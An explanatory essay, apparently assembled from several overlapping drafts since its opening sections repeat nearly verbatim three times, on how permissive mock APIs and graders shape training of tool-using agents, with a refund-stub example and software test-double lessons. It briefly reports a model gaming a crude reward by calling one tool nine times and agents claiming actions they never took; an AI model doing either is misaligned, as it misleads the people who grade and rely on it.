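# Permissive mock APIs and missing error states in the environments that train tool-using agents

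## How tool-using agents are trained against mock services

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate, such as a calendar, a customer database or a payment system. Developers train these agents partly by trial and error, and they often keep the trials away from the real software. The agent practises on mock services instead: code, written by hand, that stands in for the real thing. (Some environments replay recorded responses, or have a second language model make up responses as the agent goes along. Those are relatives of the mock service with problems of their own.)

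A mock is permissive when it accepts calls that the real service would refuse, or reports success when the real service would fail. An agent trained only on such a mock never sees these errors, so it may handle them badly when it first encounters them in deployment.

### Tool calls and their descriptions

When a shop's agent refunds an order, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name (`refund_order`) and named arguments (the order number, amount and reason). OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools; the model replies with a call; the application runs the matching code; the application sends the output back; and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

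The list of tools is text, and each entry has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, a machine-readable specification of the arguments and their types. For the refund tool, the schema might require a string for the order number and a number for the amount. Each entry, including any preconditions, effects and errors it specifies, is that tool's contract.

Describing the arguments does not enforce them. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a training recipe from Kuaishou's Klear Team, defines the available tool calls as

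$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{tool}} = \{(f, \text{args}) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ \text{args} \in \text{Dom}(f)\},$$

that is, every pairing of a known tool $f$ with arguments from that tool's domain. The definition is tidy, but it assumes away the awkward case. A model produces text, and the text can name a tool that does not exist or put "forty dollars" where a number belongs. OpenAI offers a strict mode that holds calls to the schema; without it, adherence is "best effort".

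Strict mode cannot catch every bad call, so the service has to check too. For example, a refund of 400 on an order that cost 40 is a valid number, and only code with access to the order table can reject it. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for servers that offer tools to language models, requires those servers to validate all inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. When a call fails one of these checks, the server can return a result flagged as an error, with a message the model can act on (the specification's example is a departure date that must be in the future). The developers of a mock have to write each of these checks themselves, and may have omitted them.

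### From rollout to reward

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first message to the final grade. A grader, which may be ordinary code or another model, gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, give a fully specified case. They trained a voice agent on the tasks of τ²-bench, a widely used suite of simulated customer-service problems, and kept its grader unchanged. The grader has five yes-or-no checks, and each task uses some subset of them:

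- the final database matches the one that results from replaying a reference solution;
- the agent's replies contain the required information;
- the agent called the required write tools with correct arguments;
- the user's device ended in the right state;
- certain statements about the conversation hold, for example that the agent confirmed the refund.

Each check scores 0 or 1, and the rollout's reward is the product of these scores, $R = \prod_c r_c$, so a single failed check makes the reward zero.

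Nearly all the early rollouts scored zero, so training had few differences in score to learn from. Fan and colleagues therefore added 0.1 for every tool call that succeeded and subtracted 0.1 for every call that failed. This distinction is informative in their environment because an invalid or unauthorised call returns an error and leaves the database unchanged. On a mock that never fails, the same rule would reward every call, sensible or not.

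Graders differ in what they check, which strongly affects which flaws in a permissive mock go unnoticed. Some check stored state. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares the database before and after the rollout to see whether the email went to the right person or the file to the right folder. The usual argument for this design, repeated in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), is that different sequences of calls can satisfy the same request. But comparing states can't show whether the agent looked something up, because lookups don't change the database. When Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) filtered rollouts for training data in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, they therefore required an exact match of the call sequence for read-only tasks. *EnvFactory* (2026) combines the two signals in a weighted sum and subtracts a penalty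 for length.

Other graders read the transcript, meaning the record of calls and messages. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, trained small models on imitations of Jira, an issue tracker, and Confluence, a wiki, with rewards computed entirely from the list of tool calls. Most of their rewards give credit for each correct argument and subtract for duplicate or invented calls. One is cruder: it gave 0.25 per tool call, up to a maximum of 1, with no penalty for excess. One rollout called the same tool nine times and got full marks. (They report this themselves and leave the scenario out of their main claims.)

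Whether a transcript passes can also depend heavily on how it is graded. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) graded the same conversations with simple rules and with five language-model judges. To pass the rules, an agent had to call every required tool, recover from any call to a tool it did not have, and bring the conversation to an end. Ministral-8B passed 86.8% of the time under the rules and 10.8% on average under the judges, who also considered whether it had completed the task, followed the workflow and claimed actions it never took. I would not treat the lower figure as the truth either, since the judges agreed with one another only moderately (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

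## How tool-using agents are trained against mock services

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate, such as a calendar, a customer database or a payment system. Developers train these agents partly by trial and error, and they often keep the trials away from the real software. The agent practises on mock services instead: code, written by hand, that stands in for the real thing. (Some environments replay recorded responses, or have a second language model make up responses as the agent goes along. Those are relatives of the mock service, with problems of their own.)

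A mock is permissive when it accepts calls that the real service would refuse, or reports success when the real service would fail. An agent trained only on such a mock never sees these refusals and failures, so it may handle them badly when it first encounters them in deployment.

### Tool calls and their descriptions

When a shop's agent refunds an order, its model writes a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and named arguments. Here the tool is `refund_order`, and the arguments are an order number, an amount and a reason. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools; the model replies with a call; the application runs the matching code; the application sends the output back; and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

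The list of tools is text. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description of when and how to use it, and a schema that specifies its arguments and their types in machine-readable form. The refund tool's schema might require a string for the order number and a number for the amount. Each entry, including anything it states about preconditions, effects and errors, is that tool's contract.

Describing the arguments does not enforce them. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a training recipe from Kuaishou's Klear Team, defines the available tool calls as

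$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{tool}} = \{(f, \text{args}) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ \text{args} \in \text{Dom}(f)\},$$

that is, every pairing of a known tool $f$ with arguments from that tool's domain. The definition is tidy, but it assumes away the awkward case. A model produces text, and the text can name a tool that does not exist or put "forty dollars" where a number belongs. OpenAI offers a strict mode that holds calls to the schema; without it, adherence is "best effort".

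Strict mode still cannot catch every error. A refund of 400 on an order that cost 40 is a valid number, and only code with access to the order table can reject it, so the service has to check calls too. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for servers that offer tools to language models, requires those servers to validate all inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. When a call fails a check, the server can return a result flagged as an error, with a message the model can act on (the specification's example is a departure date that must be in the future). In a mock, someone has to write each of these checks, and may not have done so.

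### From rollout to reward

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the first message to the final grade. A grader, which may be ordinary code or another model, gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-scoring rollouts.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, give a fully specified case. They trained a voice agent on the tasks of τ²-bench, a widely used suite of simulated customer-service problems, and kept its grader unchanged. The grader has five yes-or-no checks, and each task uses some subset of them:

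- the final database matches the one that results from replaying a reference solution;
- the agent's replies contain the required information;
- the agent called the required write tools with correct arguments;
- the user's device ended in the right state;
- certain statements about the conversation hold, for example that the agent confirmed the refund.

Each check scores 0 or 1, and the reward is the product of these scores, $R = \prod_c r_c$, so a rollout that fails any check gets a reward of zero.

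Before training, nearly all rollouts scored zero, which left little to compare. Fan and colleagues therefore added 0.1 for every tool call that succeeded and subtracted 0.1 for every call that failed. This rule is informative in their environment because invalid or unauthorised calls return an error and leave the database unchanged. On a mock that never fails, the same rule would reward every call, sensible or not.

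Graders check different things, which greatly affects which faults in a permissive mock go unnoticed. Some check stored state. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) compares the database before and after the rollout to see whether the email went to the right person or the file to the right folder. The usual argument for this design, repeated in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), is that different sequences of calls can satisfy the same request. However, a state check can't verify that the agent looked something up, because reading doesn't change the database. For tasks that only read, *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead required an exact match of the call sequence when filtering rollouts for training data. *EnvFactory* (2026) combines the two signals in a weighted sum and subtracts a penalty for length.

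Other graders read the transcript, meaning the record of calls and messages. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, trained small models on imitations of Jira, an issue tracker, and Confluence, a wiki, and computed the rewards entirely from the list of tool calls. Most of these rewards give credit for correct arguments and subtract for duplicate or invented calls. One is cruder: 0.25 per tool call, up to a maximum of 1, with no penalty for excess. In one rollout an untrained model called the same tool nine times and got full marks. (Vissa and colleagues report this themselves and leave the scenario out of their main claims.)

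The same transcript can also get very different results under different grading methods. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) graded conversations with both simple rules and five language-model judges. The rules checked whether the agent had called every required tool, recovered from any call to a tool it did not have, and ended the conversation. The judges also considered whether it had completed the task, followed the workflow and claimed actions it never took. One model, Ministral-8B, passed 86.8% of the time under the rules and 10.8% on average under the judges. The lower figure is not definitive, because the judges agreed only moderately (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

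Different versions of the same benchmark can use different graders. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), τ²-bench v0.2.0 graded its retail tasks on the final database and required outputs, while v1.0.0 pairs the database check with statements that a language model judges. Only 40 of the 112 retail tasks under the v1.0.0 scheme have such statements.

### Why developers write mocks

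The most obvious reason to use mock services is that calls to live ones have real consequences. Laskar and colleagues at the communications company Dialpad ruled out live tools for large-scale testing because of rate limits, the risk of changing real customers' data, and the frequent lack of an isolated test environment. Li and colleagues add that live services make results hard to reproduce. Every rollout of a task should start from the same state. A mock can restore that state from a snapshot, but a live payment system can't be reset after it has paid somebody. *Firefly* (2026) also notes that live services change over time, become unavailable and throttle the repeated calls that training makes.

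Training an agent can take millions of tool calls. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case of 16 attempts at one task with about 10 tool calls each, or 160 calls in total. At that rate, one pass over the paper's dataset of 15,096 tasks would take about 2.4 million calls. A service limited to ten requests a minute would need about 168 days to answer them, and a paid service would also charge for them.

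A language model can play the service, but *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) describes such simulators as prone to hallucination and inconsistent tracking of state. Mock services written in code are deterministic, but they require manual engineering. That work probably explains much of their permissiveness, since each rule of the real service is more code to write and test, and an agent that behaves well never triggers most of it. But leaving rules out can make the simulated responses unrepresentative, which *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how teams run reinforcement learning in practice, lists among the things that can distort learning.

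### A refund tool that never refuses

Here is the shop's refund tool as a hurried developer might mock it:

```python
def refund_order(order_id, amount, reason):
    """Refund a delivered order.

    order_id: the order to refund
    amount:   sum to pay back, at most what the customer paid
    reason:   short note for the records
    """
    return {"status": "success"}
```

The description is fine. The body ignores it. The real service, in this invented example, works by these rules:

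- The order exists, and the customer has received it.
- The amount is a number no larger than the sum paid.
- The caller has the right to act on that order.
- The service takes ten requests a minute and refuses the rest.
- A timeout may arrive after the service has already booked the refund.

Software engineers have used stand-ins like this for decades. A stub is good enough for some purposes, such as checking whether an agent picks the refund tool at the right moment and fills in three arguments. It falls short of the real service in five ways, though the last appears only once the mock holds data.

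| Gap | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Malformed arguments accepted | An amount of "forty dollars", or 400 on an order that cost 40, returns success. |
| Success without effect | The response reports a refund, but no record changes and no money moves. |
| Missing permission checks | One customer's agent can refund another customer's order. |
| Missing faults | The thousandth call in a minute works like the first, and no call ever times out. |
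| Exposed internal state | A fuller mock looks the order up and returns the whole stored row, including a fraud score that the real service keeps to itself. |

The stub lacks the validation, access control and rate limits that the Model Context Protocol requires of servers, but that requirement doesn't apply to a function in a training script.

The stub confirms refunds that were never issued. The timeout rule matters because the real service can make the opposite error, issuing a refund without confirming it. An agent that treats every missing confirmation as a failure will retry and may refund the customer twice.

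The grader determines which of these gaps can affect the reward. A grader that reads the transcript can confirm that the agent requested 40 on the right order, and can penalize a request for 400 even though the stub accepted it. It cannot confirm that a refund took place. A grader that reads stored state could, but this stub stores nothing. If the developer adds an order table but not the rules, the state grader will catch an excessive refund whenever the resulting balance differs from the reference solution's, but the agent still gets no error message to read and recover from during the rollout.

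### How much error handling existing mocks include

Few published environments are as bare as the stub, and they leave out different things.

Li and colleagues built mocks of Gmail, Slack and three other office services that are among the stricter examples, with the same endpoints, response formats and error codes as the originals. They recorded requests and responses from real accounts, compared the mocks' responses against them, and found 11 recurring classes of bug in the mocks. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes another environment that enforces rules. It runs a call only after checking that the participant proposing it owns the tool and that the arguments are admissible.

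The Jira and Confluence mocks that Vissa and colleagues built are moderately permissive. They follow the public formats closely and refuse some calls, such as a request to create a page without a parent page in the named space. But Vissa and colleagues state that matching the format does not guarantee robustness to rate limits, permission errors, partial responses or delays before a change becomes visible. They propose fault injection, deliberately feeding the agent failures, as a later step. Average reward on page creation rose from 0.35 for the prompted model to 1.00 after training, but this was measured without fault injection, on a handful of prompts that were also the training prompts.

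## How tool-using agents are trained against mock services

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate, such as a calendar, a customer database or a payment system. Developers train these agents partly by trial and error, and they often keep the trials away from the real software. The agent practises on mock services instead: code, written by hand, that stands in for the real thing. (Some environments replay recorded responses, or have a second language model make up responses as the agent goes along. Those are relatives of the mock service, with problems of their own.)

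A mock is permissive when it accepts calls that the real service would refuse, or reports success when the real service would fail. An agent trained only on such a mock has never seen those errors, so it may handle them badly when it first encounters them in deployment.

### Tool calls and their descriptions

When a shop's agent refunds an order, the model writes a tool call for the application to run. The call is a structured request with a tool name, such as `refund_order`, and named arguments, such as an order number, an amount and a reason. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes five steps: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools; the model replies with a call; the application runs the matching code; the application sends the output back; and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

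The list of tools is text, and each entry has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments and their types. For the refund tool, the schema might require a string for the order number and a number for the amount. Each entry, including any description of preconditions, effects and errors, is the tool's contract.

Describing the arguments does not enforce them. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a training recipe from Kuaishou's Klear Team, defines the available tool calls as

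$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{tool}} = \{(f, \text{args}) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ \text{args} \in \text{Dom}(f)\},$$

that is, every pairing of a known tool $f$ with arguments from that tool's domain. The definition is tidy, but it assumes away the awkward case. A model produces text, and the text can name a tool that does not exist or put "forty dollars" where a number belongs. OpenAI offers a strict mode that holds calls to the schema; without it, adherence is "best effort".

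Strict mode cannot catch every bad call. A refund of 400 on an order that cost 40 is a valid number, and only code with access to the order table can reject it, so the service has to check calls too. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for servers that offer tools to language models, requires those servers to validate all inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. When a call fails a check, the server can return an error message the model can act on (the specification's example is that a departure date must be in the future). The developer of a mock has to write each of these checks and may have left some out.

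### From rollout to reward

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the first message to the final grade. A grader, which may be ordinary code or another model, gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, give a fully specified case. They trained a voice agent on the tasks of τ²-bench, a widely used suite of simulated customer-service problems, and kept its grader unchanged. The grader has five yes-or-no checks, and each task uses some subset of them:

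- the final database matches the one that results from replaying a reference solution;
- the agent's replies contain the required information;
- the agent called the required write tools with correct arguments;
- the user's device ended in the right state;
- certain statements about the conversation hold, for example that the agent confirmed the refund.

Each check scores 0 or 1, and the reward is the product of these scores, $R = \prod_c r_c$, so a rollout that fails any check gets a reward of 0.

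At first, most attempts at a given task failed, so training had few differences between attempts to learn from. Fan and colleagues therefore added 0.1 to the reward for each successful tool call and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one. This rule is informative in their environment because an invalid or unauthorised call returns an error and leaves the database unchanged. On a mock that never returns errors, the same rule would reward every call, sensible or not.

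Graders check different evidence, which considerably affects which flaws in a permissive mock go undetected. Some check stored state. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) compares the database before and after the rollout to see whether the email went to the right person or the file to the right folder. The usual argument for this design, repeated in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), is that different sequences of calls can satisfy the same request. But comparing states can't verify lookups, because they don't change the database. When Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) filtered rollouts for training data in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, they instead required an exact match of the call sequence for tasks that only read. *EnvFactory* (2026) combines the two signals in a weighted sum and subtracts a penalty for length.

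Other graders read the transcript, meaning the record of calls and messages. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, trained small models on imitations of Jira, an issue tracker, and Confluence, a wiki, and computed the rewards entirely from the list of tool calls. Most of these rewards give credit for correct arguments and subtract for duplicate or invented calls. One is cruder: 0.25 per tool call, up to a maximum of 1, with no penalty for excess. In one rollout a model called the same tool nine times and got full marks. (Vissa and colleagues report this themselves and leave the scenario out of their main claims.)

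Whether a transcript passes can also depend on how it is graded. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) graded conversations with simple rules and with five language-model judges. The rules checked whether the agent had called every required tool, recovered from any call to a tool it did not have, and ended the conversation. Ministral-8B passed 86.8% of the time under the rules but 10.8% on average under the judges, which also considered whether it had completed the task, followed the workflow, and claimed actions it never took. The lower figure is not definitive, because the judges agreed with one another only moderately (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

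Different versions of the same benchmark can use different graders. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), τ²-bench v0.2.0 graded its retail tasks on the final database and on required outputs, while v1.0.0 pairs the database check with statements that a language model judges. Only 40 of the 112 retail tasks graded this way have any such statements.

### Why developers write mocks

The most obvious reason to train agents against mock services is that calls to live ones have real effects. Laskar and colleagues, who work at the communications company Dialpad, ruled out live tools for large-scale testing because of rate limits, the risk of changing real customers' data, and the frequent lack of an isolated test environment. Li and colleagues add that live services make results hard to reproduce. Every rollout of a task should start from the same state, which a mock can restore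 from a snapshot, but a live payment system can't be reset after it has paid somebody. *Firefly* (2026) also notes that live services change over time, become unavailable, and throttle the repeated calls that training makes.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 16 attempts at one task with 10 tool calls each, for a total of 160 calls. At that rate, one pass over the paper's dataset of 15,096 tasks would take about 2.4 million calls, and a service limited to ten requests a minute would need about 168 days to answer them.

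A mock service can be hand-written code or a language model playing the service. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) calls language-model simulators prone to hallucination and inconsistent tracking of state. Code is deterministic but requires manual engineering, which probably explains much of the permissiveness. Each rule of the real service is more code to write and test, and an agent that behaves well never triggers most of it. Leaving those rules out may still harm training. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the infrastructure behind reinforcement learning, lists unrepresentative simulated responses among the things that can distort learning.

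### A refund tool that never refuses

Here is the shop's refund tool as a hurried developer might mock it:

```python
def refund_order(order_id, amount, reason):
    """Refund a delivered order.

    order_id: the order to refund
    amount:   sum to pay back, at most what the customer paid
    reason:   short note for the records
    """
    return {"status": "success"}
```

The description is fine. The body ignores it. The real service, in this invented example, works by these rules:

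- The order exists, and the customer has received it.
- The amount is a number no larger than the sum paid.
- The caller has the right to act on that order.
- The service takes ten requests a minute and refuses the rest.
- A timeout may arrive after the service has already booked the refund.

Software engineers have long used stubs like this in tests, and this one is good enough for some purposes, such as checking whether an agent picks the refund tool at the right moment and fills in three arguments. It falls short of the real service in five ways, though the last appears only once the mock holds data.

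| Gap | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Malformed arguments accepted | An amount of "forty dollars", or 400 on an order that cost 40, returns success. |
| Success without effect | The response reports a refund, but no record changes and no money moves. |
| Missing permission checks | One customer's agent can refund another customer's order. |
| Missing faults | The thousandth call in a minute works like the first, and no call ever times out. |
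| Exposed internal state | A fuller mock looks the order up and returns the whole stored row, including a fraud score that the real service keeps to itself. |

The stub reports success without issuing a refund. The timeout rule concerns the opposite case, since the real service can issue a refund without confirming it. An agent that treats every missing confirmation as a failure will try again and may pay the customer twice.

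The grader determines which of these gaps can affect the reward. A grader that reads the transcript can confirm that the agent requested a refund of 40 on the right order, and can mark it down for requesting 400 even though the stub accepted the request. It cannot confirm that a refund took place. A grader that reads stored state could, but this stub stores nothing. If the developer adds an order table but still leaves out the rules, the state grader will catch an excessive refund because the final balance differs from the reference solution's, but the agent still gets no error message to recover from during the rollout.

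### How much error handling existing mocks include

Published environments are mostly less bare than the stub, and they leave out different things.

Li and colleagues' mocks are among the stricter ones. They imitate Gmail, Slack and three other office services, using the same endpoints, response formats and error codes as the originals. The team recorded requests and responses from real accounts, compared the mocks' responses with them, and found 11 recurring classes of bug in the mocks. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes another environment that enforces its rules. Before running a call, it checks that the participant proposing the call owns the tool and that the arguments are admissible.

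The Jira and Confluence mocks that Vissa and colleagues built follow the public formats closely and refuse some invalid calls. Creating a page, for instance, requires a parent page in the named space. But they warn that matching the format does not guarantee robustness to rate limits, permission errors, partial responses or delays before a change becomes visible. They propose fault injection, which means deliberately exposing the agent to failures, as a later step. Average reward on page creation rose from 0.35 for the prompted model to 1.00 after training, but they measured this on the same mock and the same handful of prompts that they used for training.

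*CUA-Gym* (2026), a set of imitation web applications for agents that operate a screen, deliberately omits sign-in and replaces payment processing with a deterministic stub. These simplifications do little harm when an agent is learning to navigate a page, but without sign-in, no action can fail because a session has expired.

*ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates environments automatically, makes a quarter of all calls return an error, either 429 (too many requests) or 500 (internal server error). It also argues that mocks are a sufficient proxy for real services because the interface, not the server-side code, determines which skills an agent needs, including error recovery. The refund example weakens this argument, since the stub and the real service have the same interface and everything an agent might have to recover from is on the server side. The injected errors make up for only part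 of this difference. A 429 or a 500 gives the agent a reason to wait and retry, but the agent would not learn from either that the amount exceeded what the customer paid.

A mock service can return errors and still give stable responses. Lyu and colleagues make a reasonable argument for stability: if the same call in the same state gets different answers across attempts, training cannot distinguish a good choice from a lucky one. A language model simulates their tools, so they keep a table of earlier calls and reuse the answers. This is a reason to avoid randomness, but a mock can also refuse requests consistently, for example by rejecting a request for 400 on a 40 order every time. Only intermittent faults, such as timeouts, make results harder to reproduce, and a developer can fix their schedule in advance.

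Some researchers consider tool errors useful for training. *Klear-AgentForge* says that realistic error handling teaches agents to recover from errors, although the passage is about real tools such as code execution engines. Fang and colleagues keep rollouts in which a tool call returned an error, if they pass the other filters, because they expect such examples to make the model more robust. The refund stub would produce no such rollouts because it never returns an error.

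## What software engineers learned from test doubles

Programmers used stand-ins for payment systems and mail servers long before anyone trained a language model with them. The stand-ins were for unit tests, which are short programs that run one piece of code and check the result. That code usually depends on other components, and some of those are too slow, expensive or risky to run hundreds of times a day, so the test replaces them with something simpler. These programmers would recognize the refund stub that returns success for every call, as well as the problems it causes.

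### Five kinds of double

Gerard Meszaros (2007) gave these stand-ins a general name, "test double", after the stunt double in films. Martin Fowler adopted his vocabulary in the essay *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007), which defines five kinds:

- A dummy fills a place in a list of arguments, and nothing ever uses it.
- A stub gives canned answers to the calls the test makes, and usually doesn't respond to anything else.
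- A spy is a stub that also records how the program called it.
- A mock starts with a list of the calls it should receive, and the test fails if the program makes different ones.
- A fake has a working implementation with some shortcut that makes it unfit for production, such as a database held in memory.

As a stub, `refund_order` needs only the one line `return {"status": "success"}`. As a fake, it needs a table of orders and some of the shop's rules:

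```python
def refund_order(order_id, amount, reason):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None or not order["delivered"]:
        return {"status": "error", "message": "no delivered order with this number"}
    if amount > order["paid"] - order["refunded"]:
        return {"status": "error", "message": "amount exceeds the sum paid"}
    order["refunded"] += amount
    return {"status": "success"}
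```

This version rejects a refund of 400 on an order that cost 40, and it rejects a second full refund because it records the first. It is still permissive, because it accepts a refund of minus 40, which raises the amount the customer can claim later, and it never checks who is calling.

The Clean Code Blog (2014) separates fakes from the other four kinds of test double because only fakes have business behaviour. Its example is an authorizer that admits anyone named Bob. The post also warns that fakes can get extremely complicated, which is one reason a developer in a hurry writes a stub instead.

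Few people use these terms strictly. Meszaros's cross-reference in *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies* lists authors who use "fake", "dummy" or "mock" for what he calls a stub, and many programmers and agent researchers use "mock" for every kind of test double. Strictly, a mock service in a training environment is a stub or a fake. The one-line refund function is a stub, while the imitation Gmail in ClawsBench, which stores messages and returns error codes, is a fake.

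Fowler also distinguishes state verification from behaviour verification. His example is an order for 50 units of whisky from a warehouse that holds exactly 50. State verification runs the code, then checks that the order is complete and the warehouse is empty. Behaviour verification examines whether the order made the right calls, first to confirm that the warehouse had 50 units and then to remove them. Agent graders similarly examine either stored state or the transcript, and each kind misses the same things as its counterpart in software testing. Fowler gives a cache as an example of where state verification fails, because the cache's contents don't reveal whether a request found its answer there. A grader that compares databases likewise can't tell whether an agent looked something up.

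### How a test passes while the program fails

A stub that accepts everything can be adequate. In *Test Doubles*, a chapter in *Software Engineering at Google*, Trenk and Bly show a stub for a credit card service whose charging function returns true for every card and amount. They use it to test that a payment program rejects an expired card. The program should do that before it contacts the service, so the stub's answer doesn't affect the result.

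The difficulty starts when the answer matters. Suppose the shop has a program that handles returned goods, and its developer tests it like this:

```python
def process_return(order, service):
    reply = service.refund_order(order["id"], order["paid"], "returned")
    order["refunded"] = (reply["status"] == "success")

def test_process_return():
    service = Mock()
    service.refund_order.return_value = {"status": "success"}
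    order = {"id": "A17", "paid": 40}

    process_return(order, service)

    assert order["refunded"]
    service.refund_order.assert_called_once_with("A17", 40, "returned")
```

`Mock`, from Python's standard testing library, supplies a canned answer here and records the call, so the last two lines can check both the order's state and the program's behaviour. The test passes, and the program works on the day the developer writes the test.

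Then the payment company changes its service to take amounts in cents. Nobody edits the test, and it still passes because it never contacts the service. In production, the service receives 40, pays the customer 40 cents and reports success. The program marks the order as refunded. The customer is short by 39.60, and no log contains an error.

More assertions would not have helped. The last line of the test does check the amount, but it compares it with the number the developer believed was right, so the test shows only that the program matches the developer's understanding of the service. Programmers call the habit of relying on such tests over-mocking. *On Mocks and Mockist Testing* (2010) says that every so often somebody posts the complaint that they mocked an object, its interface changed, and their tests still passed because they used mocks.

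Whether a fake would have caught the error depends on who maintains it. If the payment company publishes a fake and updates it along with the service, a test that checks the outstanding balance fails as soon as the shop installs the new version. A fake written by the shop's developer would be based on the same mistaken belief as the stub. Trenk and Bly acknowledge that writing a fake is hard because it has to behave like the real implementation both now and in the future.

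### What Google's engineers advise

Trenk and Bly use "fidelity" to mean how closely a double resembles the real thing. Their example of a useless double is a database double that ignores whatever a program writes to it and always returns empty results. They don't ask for perfect fidelity, because a double often has to be much simpler than the original to be useful in a test.

Their advice comes from a bad experience with mocking frameworks, which are libraries that create a double in a line or two. When these arrived at Google, engineers used them for nearly everything. It took them several years and a very large number of tests to notice that the tests, though easy to write, needed constant maintenance and rarely found bugs. Many engineers there now avoid the frameworks, though Trenk and Bly say that practice still varies widely between teams. This is testimony from insiders at one company,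 without counts of bugs found or hours spent. However, it covers a very large body of code, and the writers are criticizing their own employer's past habits.

Software engineers now recommend using the real implementation wherever it is fast, deterministic and has simple dependencies. Nobody should write a double for a date or an amount of money, for example. When the real implementation is impractical, a fake is often the best choice. Tests that rely on doubles often need support from larger tests that run the real implementation.

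Fowler describes this preference as one of two schools. Classical testers use real objects where they can and doubles where the real object is awkward. Mockist testers use a mock for any object with interesting behaviour. The quarrel matters less for a refund tool than for most code, because a service that moves money is awkward by anyone's standard and both schools would replace it. What remains is the choice between a stub and a fake, and whether anyone ever compares the double with the original. (The ClawsBench team did.)

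### Which dependencies developers replace

Mocking is common. *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks* (2022) cites Xiao and colleagues, who found it in 66% of 264 open-source projects from the Apache Software Foundation.

*Exploring Challenges in Test Mocking* (2025) summarizes two studies by Spadini and colleagues on what developers choose to mock. In the first, they examined more than 2,000 test dependencies in open-source and industrial projects and found that developers often mock external resources, such as databases and web services, to avoid complexity and slow tests. In the second, broader study, they inspected over 2,000 uses of mocks and surveyed more than 100 developers. Respondents mostly mocked infrastructure and rarely mocked the classes that express their own business rules.

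This division of labour is sensible, but the dependencies that developers replace are mostly the ones that can time out, refuse a request or go down. If the replacements are all stubs that always succeed, no test runs the code meant to handle those failures.

Spadini and colleagues also studied how mocks change as a project ages. The refund test suggests that mocks have to change partly because the service does, and somebody has to notice each change and copy it into the double by hand.

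### Errors that arrived and went unhandled

Neglected error handling can do serious damage. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, which store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They sampled at random from severe failures dated 2010 or later, excluding any that appeared to come from in-house testing. Two people classified each failure separately before agreeing on a verdict, and the team reproduced 73 by hand.

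Forty-eight of the 198 failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost data. Yuan and colleagues traced 92% of these to code that mishandled a survivable error, even though the software had signalled it explicitly with an exception or an error code. Only 25% of the non-catastrophic failures involved bad error handling.

Simple testing of the error-handling code could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, the handler was empty, only wrote to a log, shut down the whole cluster in response to an overly general exception, or contained a comment such as "TODO". In the other 23%, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the bug.

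When a table grows too large, HBase, a database, splits it by removing the old entry from its index and creating new ones. In one case, an unreliable file system caused a split to fail after the old entry had been removed but before the new ones existed. The handler caught the exception but only logged "split failed", and the data was lost. Adding a retry fixed the bug.

In nearly every failure, the developers had anticipated that an error might occur and had written code to catch it, but had neglected the response. The same could happen to an agent even if its mock returns errors. The agent must receive errors to learn to deal with them, but it can also read an error message and carry on as if nothing had happened.

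These percentages describe a narrow population. Yuan and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond data-intensive systems, and the catastrophic group has only 48 cases, 21 of them from HBase. The five systems had also been through heavy testing, including random error injection, so the sample consists of bugs that testing missed, which probably raises the share involving rare error paths. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, because the team then built a tool, Aspirator, that searches source code for the crude mistakes. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the bugs and bad practices it found in nine distributed systems.

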